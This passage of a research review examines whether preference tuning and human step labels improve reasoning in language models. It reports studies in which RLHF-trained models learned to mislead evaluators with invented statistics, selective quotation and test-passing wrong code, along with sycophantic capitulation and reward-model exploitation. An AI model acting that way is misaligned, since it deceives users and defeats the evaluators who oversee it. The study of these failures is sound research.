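The Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B originally scored 45.2% on the MATH subset. Without thinking, it fell to 28.8% after fine-tuning on 6,000 answers written by Google's Gemini, then rose to 50.6% after training with the preference reward, so three quarters of the gain only recovered what fine-tuning had lost. The thinking version only returned to 45.2%. The Instruct version of Qwen2.5 7B began at 74.6%, fell to between 54% and 63% after fine-tuning and recovered only to about 65%. The preference reward did not consistently improve any of the models on a set of logic puzzles.

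Bhaskar and colleagues also showed that a thinking model readily picks up an irrelevant preference. They added a bonus to the reward for any answer containing the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, 96% of the thinking model's answers contained it, compared with 19% for the model without thinking, which caught up by step 100. Reinforcement learning can teach a new habit quickly, but whether that habit is better reasoning depends on what the reward measures.

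### Learning from two weak answers

The strongest evidence that preference tuning can improve reasoning comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is better than what the model could write itself.

Imitation moves a model towards the example, whereas DPO moves it in the direction from the worse answer to the better one and can take it far past both. An experiment on style shows the difference. Llama 3.2 3B normally uses an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings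 made almost no difference.

The same should apply to quality. Two small models from the same family make many of the same mistakes, and these largely cancel when training raises the probability of the larger model's answer and lowers that of the smaller model's. The model being trained then mostly learns what the larger model does better, such as keeping track of quantities or checking a total.

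To test this at full scale, Geng and colleagues took the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from before preference tuning and the 271,000 prompts from Tülu 3's preference data. They had two small models each answer every prompt, and labelled the answer from the larger of the two as better. The original Tülu 3 pairs used answers from much larger models, and GPT-4o chose between them at a cost of about $10,000.

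| Preferred model over rejected model | Preferred model's GSM8K score | Tülu's GSM8K score after DPO | Preferred model's MATH score | Tülu's MATH score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | – | 76.0 | – | 31.2 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 41.6 | 39.9 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
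| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 84.2 | – | 42.6 |

Preference training with the first pair of small models raised Tülu's GSM8K score by 5.5 points, but the preferred Llama model scored only 0.3 points below Tülu before training. The smaller Qwen pair is a better test because its preferred model scored almost ten points below Tülu on GSM8K, and Tülu still gained 3.8 points. Imitating such a model should make Tülu worse. When the researchers fine-tuned Tülu directly on answers from Qwen models of different sizes, it improved on average only if the Qwen model was stronger than Tülu.

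The gains on MATH are larger but provide less evidence about learning from weak answers. All three preferred models already scored 8 to 32 points higher than Tülu on MATH, so Tülu may simply have learned methods from their solutions.

How much Tülu improved depended on the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers. The researchers trained it on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers out of five. Tülu's overall performance improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of either of the next two largest models made it worse. During that training, Tülu became less likely to give either answer. Both were much better than its own, so the researchers suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour.

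### The reversed-label control

Preference tuning might improve scores for reasons unrelated to the labels, such as practice with longer answers. Geng and colleagues checked this in a separate experiment with 50,000 prompts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B, then repeated the training with the labels reversed.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | Big-Bench Hard | Average of eight tests |
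|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 43.0 | 72.7 | 63.9 |
| Imitate its own answers | 82.9 | 42.2 | 72.1 | 62.7 |
| Prefer its own answers | 84.2 | 43.5 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Prefer the weaker model's answers | 83.4 | 42.3 | 72.1 | 63.2 |

The average rose by 0.4 points with the correct labels and fell by 0.7 with the reversed ones, so the direction of the preference mattered. The evidence for reasoning is thin. The correct labels added half a point each on GSM8K and MATH, but they lowered the Big-Bench Hard score by more than the reversed labels did. This control supports the general mechanism better than it supports the 5.5-point gain, which came from different models and over five times as many prompts.

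### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove that the mechanism works in a much simpler setting. Each input $x$ is a random point in a space with $d$ dimensions. A classifier is a direction $\theta$ in that space, and it outputs "yes" for every point whose dot product with $\theta$ is positive. An unknown direction $\theta^*$ gives the correct answers, so a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

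A student $\theta_0$ trains to prefer the answers of one teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a less accurate teacher, $\theta_r$. If the two teachers agree on a point, the student learns nothing from it. Averaged over all points, the student moves in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}\right)$$

Because the first teacher is closer to $\theta^*$ than the second, this difference always points partly towards $\theta^*$, however bad both teachers are. It also points partly in irrelevant directions, which come from the teachers' errors. The student improves at first if

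$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_\Delta\rangle$$

where each $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between a classifier and $\theta^*$, with 1 meaning perfect accuracy. The vector $e_0$ is the student's error, the part of its unit-length direction at right angles to $\theta^*$, and $e_\Delta$ is the same part of the difference between the teachers. The right-hand side is large only if the teachers' errors resemble the student's. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles to each other, so this term is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers will help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

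The proof establishes the direction of the change, but the change can be tiny. If all the errors in that example are at right angles, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%. If training never stopped, the student would end up pointing along the difference between the teachers, and its accuracy would be about 57%, lower than either teacher's. The proof also assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, but language models trained on similar text probably share many mistakes.

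These experiments still weaken the argument from scarce labels. The labels in the main experiment all follow one rule, that the larger model's answer is preferred, so someone who knows the rule learns nothing more from the labels. The useful information is in the text of the answers, and DPO extracts it by contrasting them. However, the labels involved no human preferences. The Allen Institute for AI has since used the method in its Olmo 3 models.

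### Pairs of correct and incorrect solutions

Preference tuning has improved reasoning most when the preferred solutions were chosen by checking their answers against an answer key. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) started with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a program paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, producing 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. After training on these pairs, the new model wrote new solutions and the process was repeated.

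| Training | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Standard DPO on the first round of pairs | 61.8% |
| Imitating the human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| Imitating the model's own correct solutions | 65.2% |
| Their method, round 1 | 73.1% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

Round 1 used the same pairs as standard DPO but scored 11.3 points higher because of one addition to the loss:

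$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The second term rewards the model for giving the winning solution $y_w$ a high probability, as in supervised fine-tuning. $|y_w|$ is the solution's length, and $\lambda$ is the term's weight, set to 1 here. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) explains why the term helps. DPO's loss depends only on how probable the winner is relative to the loser, so it improves even if the winner becomes half as probable, as long as the loser becomes ten times less probable. The probability taken from both then goes to other answers, which may be wrong. The second term prevents this by penalising any fall in the winner's probability.

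The losing solutions also mattered, because when the model only imitated correct solutions, incorrect ones became more probable too, since the two share much of their text. New attempts helped more than extra pairs from old ones. Doubling the pairs in round 1 raised the score to 74.8%, while a second round raised it to 78.0%.

Three rounds of the method also raised the model's score from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH. Standard DPO left the MATH score at 12.4%.

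Much of this was probably elicitation. Before training, a majority vote over 32 attempts was correct on 70.7% of GSM8K problems, so the model could already solve many more problems than its single-attempt score of 55.6% suggests. After training, a single attempt was correct 81.6% of the time and the majority vote 88.7%. The gap between the two scores roughly halved, so the model had become more consistent. Because the majority-vote score rose, the model must also have come to favour the right answer on some problems where its most common answer had been wrong, although it may have solved those occasionally before. Majority voting can't show whether it had, but pass@k at a large k would help.

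*LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, cites several later methods that repeat DPO in rounds. Each round uses new preference pairs, drawn from the current model's attempts or from a stronger teacher.

### Preferences between single steps

When DPO compares whole solutions, it also lowers the probability of correct steps in the losing one, such as the final division in Beth's cookie problem. Step-DPO (2024) avoids this by putting the correct opening steps in the prompt and comparing only the next step. For Beth's cookies, the winning step would be 8 × 12 = 96 and the losing one 8 × 10 = 80. The Step-DPO paper built about 10,000 such pairs, using GPT-4 to find the first mistake.

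Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, went further and used every step. They first trained a model to score steps, without people or GPT-4. Qwen2-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and every step in a solution received the same label, correct or incorrect, according to its final answer. This is crude, since wrong solutions contain many correct steps, but with enough solutions a correct step appears more often in successful ones. The scores then set how strongly DPO pushes on each step. For a winning solution, the weight of step $i$ is

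$$w_i=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}$$

where $r_i$ is the step's score and $\gamma$ controls how much the scores matter. For a losing solution, the sign of $\gamma$ is reversed, so the push is strongest on the steps that look worst. The table gives the results for four models, with the MATH score first and the GSM8K score second.

| Starting model | Before | Standard DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
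|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 28.2 / 77.7 | 24.8 / 70.7 | 28.9 / 79.6 | 30.5 / 81.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6 / 78.5 | 23.4 / 62.3 | 31.8 / 80.1 | 35.0 / 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 51.7 / 86.4 | 51.7 / 87.3 | 52.9 / 86.6 | 53.2 / 87.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 53.9 / 88.3 | 20.0 / 27.3 | 54.9 / 88.4 | 55.4 / 89.3 |

Full-Step-DPO added 2.3 to 3.7 points to the two weaker models and 1.0 to 1.5 to the two stronger ones. Step-DPO's gains were mostly around one point, though Xu and colleagues note that their Step-DPO measurements may differ from the original paper's. These results show that gains depend on the starting model's skill, but not how they change with size, because all four models have seven or eight billion parameters.

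Standard DPO made two of the models much worse. Qwen2 fell from 88.3% to 27.3% on GSM8K. This looks like a failure of training rather than a lack of information in the labels, since Full-Step-DPO improved the same model using only the model's own solutions and the final answers. A poor DPO result is therefore weak evidence that preference pairs contain nothing useful about reasoning.

All four models had already been fine-tuned extensively on mathematics, and both step-level methods used problems derived from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. On two harder tests from other sources, Full-Step-DPO still raised scores by 0.5 to 4.7 points in seven of eight cases.

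### The share that belongs to human labels

The largest gains came from studies that used no human preference labels. The table lists a representative gain from each study and the most that human preferences could have contributed.

| Study | What decided the winner | Gain in reasoning | Possible share of human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, human-labelled datasets | People | 0.9 points on average, 2.6 at best | All of it, if it is not noise |
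| Ivison and colleagues, UltraFeedback with PPO | AI judge | 7 to 12 points on GSM8K | None |
| Hou and colleagues, 9-billion model and reward model | People and correctness labels | 3.2 points on MATH | Unknown, probably small |
| Bhaskar and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B with thinking | Reward model from human and AI preferences | 0.6 points on the MATH subset | At most 0.6 points |
| Geng and colleagues, Llama pair | Size of the model | 5.5 points on GSM8K | None |
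| Pang and colleagues | Answer key | 26 points on GSM8K | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Answer key and learned step scores | 1.0 to 3.7 points | None |

"None" means that no human labels decided which response in each pair was preferred. People still wrote the GSM8K problems and their answers, and the judge models were trained partly on human text and judgements.

Even in the first row, some of the 2.6 points may have come from the answers in the data rather than from the visitors' votes. The two Chatbot Arena datasets produced the best human-labelled results, and many of their answers came from models much stronger than a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

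A fair test would keep the prompts and answers fixed and change only who labels them. In Ivison and colleagues' study, AlpacaFarm comes closest, with one set of human labels and one from GPT-4. The reasoning score was 47.6 with the human labels and 49.1 with GPT-4's, but the GPT-4 set was twice as large and the difference is within the likely noise. Geng and colleagues did keep the answers fixed when they replaced their size rule with GPT-4o's judgements. The two agreed on 80.5% of pairs, and the resulting models performed similarly, averaging 63.4 over 11 tests with the size rule and 62.9 with GPT-4o. Neither comparison suggests that reasoning gains depend on judgement that only people can supply.

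## Human judgement of reasoning, by step and by final answer

Most of the human labels discussed so far compare whole answers to general requests. A few research teams have instead paid people to check the reasoning, often one step at a time, and their results are the strongest evidence for human data.

### Step labels and answer checks on school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two methods, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. Annotators saw a problem, its reference solution and a solution from the model, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. After cleaning, this gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, which hold at most about 1.2 kilobytes of information.

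They trained one reward model on these step labels and another on whether each solution's final answer was right, which can be checked with only an answer key. For each test problem, the language model wrote 96 solutions, and either a reward model or a majority vote chose among them. Annotators also read a sample of the solutions with correct answers to see how many contained a wrong step.

| How the model learned to solve problems | What chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
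|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

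Models trained by checking only their final answers got nearly as many answers right as models trained to imitate full solutions, but their reasoning was worse. One model trained on final answers got the right number of face masks after writing that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

The human step labels added little to this, since the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is well within the disagreement among annotators. The reward model trained on final-answer labels matched those labels 77% of the time and the human step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

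They also used the reward models to train the language model. When the model wrote one solution per problem, its error rate fell from 41.1% to 34.4% with the step-trained reward model, 35.0% with final-answer checks alone and 31.2% with the answer-trained reward model. Human step labels therefore had no clear advantage as a training signal, at least in this small quantity.

### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

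In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. They further pretrained the base version of GPT-4 on mathematical text, then trained one copy, the generator, to write solutions with one step per line. Labellers marked the steps in order as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems.

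The researchers chose most of these solutions because they had a wrong final answer but scored highly with the current reward model, so each must contain at least one mistake that the model missed. In simulations with smaller models, choosing solutions at random took about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same result.

Another copy of the model became the scorer. It learned to predict the human label after each step, and the score of a whole solution was the probability that every step was right:

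$$\text{score}(y)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that step $i$ is correct. For Beth's cookies, step probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99 would give a correct solution a score of 0.96. If the scorer gave the step that treats a dozen as ten a probability of 0.05, the wrong solution could score at most 0.05.

The generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The solution that the step-trained scorer ranked highest had the right final answer on 78.2% of the problems. The scorer's lead over majority voting and over an answer-trained reward model grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the step-trained scorer chose the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for majority voting.

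The two scorers had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. Training on step labels produced better scorers than training on final-answer labels at every quantity of data. The labels in that experiment came from the large scorer because human labels would have cost too much.

This is the most impressive result for human labels on reasoning, and the labels were few by the standards of pretraining. With three options each, 800,000 labels hold at most about 160 kilobytes, roughly double the ceiling for InstructGPT's rankings. But the scorer only ranked solutions, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use it to train the generator. The generator must therefore already have been able to reach the right answer at least sometimes on 78.2% of the problems, though on some it succeeded in only a few percent of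 attempts. The labels elicited this ability by helping to select correct solutions that the generator could already write. In Ivison and colleagues' study, DPO on pairs from PRM800K added only about two points.

The scorer's extra pretraining included about 500 million tokens of what the paper lists as "critiques grading data", so it didn't learn to judge mathematics from the labels alone either.

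### What replaced human step labels

Step labels are expensive, so researchers soon found ways to produce them without people. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) has a model continue a solution several times from a given step and labels the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. It also used the resulting reward model to train the generator, which Lightman and colleagues did not do. This training raised Mistral-7B's score from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduced the computation needed for labelling by using binary search to find the first error, so that a 16-step solution takes about four rounds of continuations instead of 16. Full-Step-DPO also scores steps automatically.

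Automatic labels are less accurate than human ones because a model can recover from a wrong step and still get the right answer, or fail after a correct one. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained reward models on labels from different sources and tested them in two ways. In one test, the reward models had to find the first wrong step in a solution, and were scored by combining their accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. In the other, they had to pick the best of eight solutions.

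| Source of the step labels | Samples | Finding the first wrong step | Picking the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Training on human labels clearly worked best for finding mistakes, even with the least data. It did not help in picking solutions, as all four reward models did slightly worse than a majority vote (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues point out that a picked solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even when its steps are flawed, so a reward model is not penalised for missing those flaws.

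Later work needed far fewer human labels because the models doing the judging could already reason. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, had a reasoning model write checks of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels, using about 8,000 step labels in total. After fine-tuning on these checks, a 14-billion-parameter model found mistakes better than a conventional reward model built from the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels. Before fine-tuning, such models often got stuck in loops or never gave a usable verdict. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from eliciting an ability the model already had, with human labels used only to filter out bad examples.

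Some developers gave up on step labels. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI projects developed, the DeepSeek R1 team tried process reward models early on and dropped them. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether one was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the key to bringing out a pretrained model's reasoning is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute, rather than large-scale human annotation. They still used human annotation for tasks that have no reliable checker, such as writing.

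Researchers have since returned to step labels for written proofs, which have no final number to check. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels on Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, so people don't have to label the steps.

### Training that raises approval but not accuracy

In the studies above, people judged reasoning on problems with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how people judge without a known answer. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

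For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. This simulated reward agreed with human evaluators almost as often as the evaluators agreed with each other.

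The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the model's answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. None of them knew which version of the model had written an answer, and the researchers paid them more for correct judgements.

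| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, the readers ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so neither group had become careless.

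Preference tuning taught these models to present wrong answers more convincingly. Their arguments had often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, but after training they were consistent and backed by invented statistics or selective quotation. Their programs became harder to read, and many wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less. The training method could therefore improve these models, and the earlier failure came from the rewards. The models were small and are now old, and the programming result relies on a simulated evaluator, so the size of the effect may differ for current systems.

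### A preference for agreement

Labellers can also favour an answer because it agrees with the user. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users sycophancy. This matters for reasoning because a user may propose a wrong solution or doubt a right one. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions after the reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

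"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human labels encourage models to agree with users. It used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and confidence, and then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, and truthful answers also had an advantage, but no single feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points.

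In a further test, crowd workers who couldn't look anything up chose between a persuasive answer that endorsed a common misconception and a helpful answer that corrected it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

Recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than this implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to rate how strongly answers in three human preference datasets supported the user's claims. People chose the more supportive answer more often than the less supportive one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. This gap was often largest where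 the user was right and agreement was the proper response. For mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the bias depends heavily on who does the labelling and what they are asked.

Sycophancy can also come from sources other than human bias. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO can make a model more sycophantic even when the preference pairs come from other models and contain no obvious flattery. In pairs where just one answer accepted a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

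Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty online workers chose between pairs of answers from Anthropic's data and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. The workers didn't notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised the rejected answer for being accurate when it contained factual errors. Real labelling projects don't swap answers, so the 91% isn't an error rate for preference data. A more worrying result is that the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

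### How much correctness a label can carry

These failures have a common cause. A label carries information about correctness only to the extent that the labeller can detect it. Suppose a labeller compares a right answer with a wrong one. The labeller notices the error with probability $d$ and then picks the right answer. If the labeller misses it, style or agreeableness decides, and the wrong answer wins with probability $a$. The chance that the label favours the right answer is

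$$q=d+(1-d)(1-a)$$

For Beth's cookies, most people would notice that a dozen is not ten. If $d$ is 0.95 and $a$ is 0.5, the label is right 97.5% of the time. For a subtle error in a long proof, $d$ might be only 0.2. If the wrong proof also reads better, so that $a$ is 0.7, the label is right only 44% of the time, and more such labels would train the reward model to favour the wrong proof more confidently. The simulated annotator that preferred direct answers to backtracking is a milder case, since all the answers it compared were correct and its preference could only reflect style.

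Training then magnifies a small bias. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 44% win rate for the right proof means the wrong one scores about 0.24 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, ideal tuning multiplies the odds of the wrong proof by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. A model that wrote each proof half the time before tuning would write the right one only 8% of the time afterwards.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. If a fraction $p$ of the starting model's answers to a prompt have some flaw, ideal tuning changes that fraction by

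$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z(x)}\,(m_1-m_0)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with the flaw and $m_0$ is the average over answers without it. The flaw spreads whenever $m_1$ is larger, and a few flawed answers with very high rewards can be enough. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the starting model almost never makes the mistake, so models that already reason reliably have less to lose from biased labels.

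Reward models are usually checked by how often they pick the preferred answer, which may not reveal wrong labels in the training data. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's data after swapping some labels at random. Swapping between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers but hardly changed how often the reward model picked the preferred one. Swapping labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did much more damage than swapping them on the 30% with the widest gaps. Subtle errors in reasoning probably produce many close pairs.

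### More time, better tools and expert labellers

Developers could respond by helping labellers notice more errors, which would raise $d$ in the formula above. Adding more labellers of the same kind would not be enough. If each is right 44% of the time, a majority vote of five is right only 39% of the time.

The evidence on whether extra time helps people judge answers is mixed. The first reward model in Wen and colleagues' study was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best. Training a language model against it still raised evaluators' approval of wrong answers by 24 points. These evaluators had a time limit, so the study doesn't show whether people with more time would have been fooled as well.

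Tools help if they catch errors that people miss. The programmers in the same study could run code, but they wrote only a few simple tests, and the trained model's programs tended to pass them. The benchmark's own tests, which averaged 34 per problem and were written without a time limit, caught the errors. Rewarding programs for passing all of those tests improved accuracy, but that reward comes from an automatic check, not human preference.

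The successful step-labelling projects also gave people a lot of help, and their labels were good partly because the labellers had the correct answers. Uesato and colleagues' annotators had a full reference solution. Lightman and colleagues' labellers knew the correct final answer, and most of the solutions they read reached a wrong answer, so they usually knew there was a mistake to find. Lightman's labellers also had to pass a 30-problem test before they could start.

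In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that expert judgement can improve reasoning when there is no answer key. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a model write the proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as complete (1), sound with minor errors (0.5) or fundamentally flawed (0). A model called the verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score.

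The verifier could earn full reward for predicting the right score even if it invented the faults. To prevent this, the mathematicians also graded its criticisms, and another model learned from those grades to check whether a reported fault was real. Shao and colleagues then used the verifier's scores as the reward for training a model to write proofs and criticise its own work honestly.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The researchers therefore ran the verifier several times on each proof and showed the faults it reported to the experts, who found it easier to confirm a fault than to search for one. If a single reading catches an error 20% of the time, 16 independent readings would catch it 97% of the time, though in practice the same model will miss some of the same errors each time. In the last two rounds of training, models did all the labelling,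 and their scores agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

With a large amount of computation per problem, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Human judgement contributed to this, but the experts scored correctness on a fixed scale rather than picking the answer they preferred. The verifier also started from a model already trained on mathematical reasoning and code, so it did not have to learn mathematics from the experts' scores.

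## Released models before and after preference tuning

Developers sometimes test a model after each stage of its training and publish the scores. These scores cover larger models and longer training than most research experiments, and compare a model with its own earlier version. But developers design each stage to produce a good model rather than a fair comparison, so the stages differ in many ways at once.

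### Early RLHF models

Ouyang and colleagues reported that, after RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. These were SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible next sentence), French-to-English translation, and DROP. Of these, DROP comes closest to testing multi-step reasoning. In one example, a passage gives the percentages of a city's population in five age groups, and the model has to identify the second-largest group.

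Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage reduced all these losses. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. Labellers liked its answers about as much as those of the version trained without the added text, and 85% of the time they preferred them to GPT-3's. People can therefore strongly prefer a model that has become slightly worse at reading and simple inference.

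Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. It greatly reduced reward, and scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, even when the penalty was based on distance from GPT-3 itself. A likely reason is that the penalty is computed only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts rarely use. The losses therefore look more like forgetting than a limit on what preferences can teach.

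The effect of RLHF also depended on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, using crowd workers' judgements of which answers were more helpful or more harmful. They skipped supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, so their results isolate the effect of RLHF better than InstructGPT's do. After RLHF, the small models did much worse across seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained only the question, and did about as well as before when it also included a few solved examples.

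The large tuned models lost their lead over the base models when both were given examples in the prompt. Such examples show a base model what kind of answer to give, but they should not have closed the gap if RLHF had added knowledge or a new skill. This suggests that RLHF had mainly taught the tuned models to recognise what the question required.

Bai and colleagues also applied RLHF on ordinary conversation to models already trained on Python code. The models' programming scores rose, which the researchers attributed to a general improvement in following instructions. They suspect that large models avoid the losses partly because they forget less during fine-tuning, and they warn that studying only small models could give the wrong impression of large ones.

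The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes a similar comparison on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7%, and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. Some individual scores fell and others rose. SAT Math went from 91.4% to 86.2%, and the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for graduate school, went from 57.5% to 67.5%. These percentages fit three fewer correct answers out of 58 and four more out of 40, so chance could explain both changes.

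The exam prompts contained example questions with worked explanations, and GPT-4 wrote out an explanation before it chose a letter. This helped the base model format its answers and work through the questions, and it did as well as the RLHF model. After RLHF, the model's confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right. The exams don't show how the two would have compared when given the questions alone, where RLHF probably helped more.

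### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

In more recent open models, AI judges or fixed rules have largely replaced people in the preference stage. Tülu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. DPO raised the eight-billion-parameter model from about 76% to 84% on GSM8K and from 31% to 42% on MATH, and RLVR then raised it only a little further, to 88% and 44%. However, many of the answers in its preference pairs came from much larger models, whose text Tülu could learn from directly.

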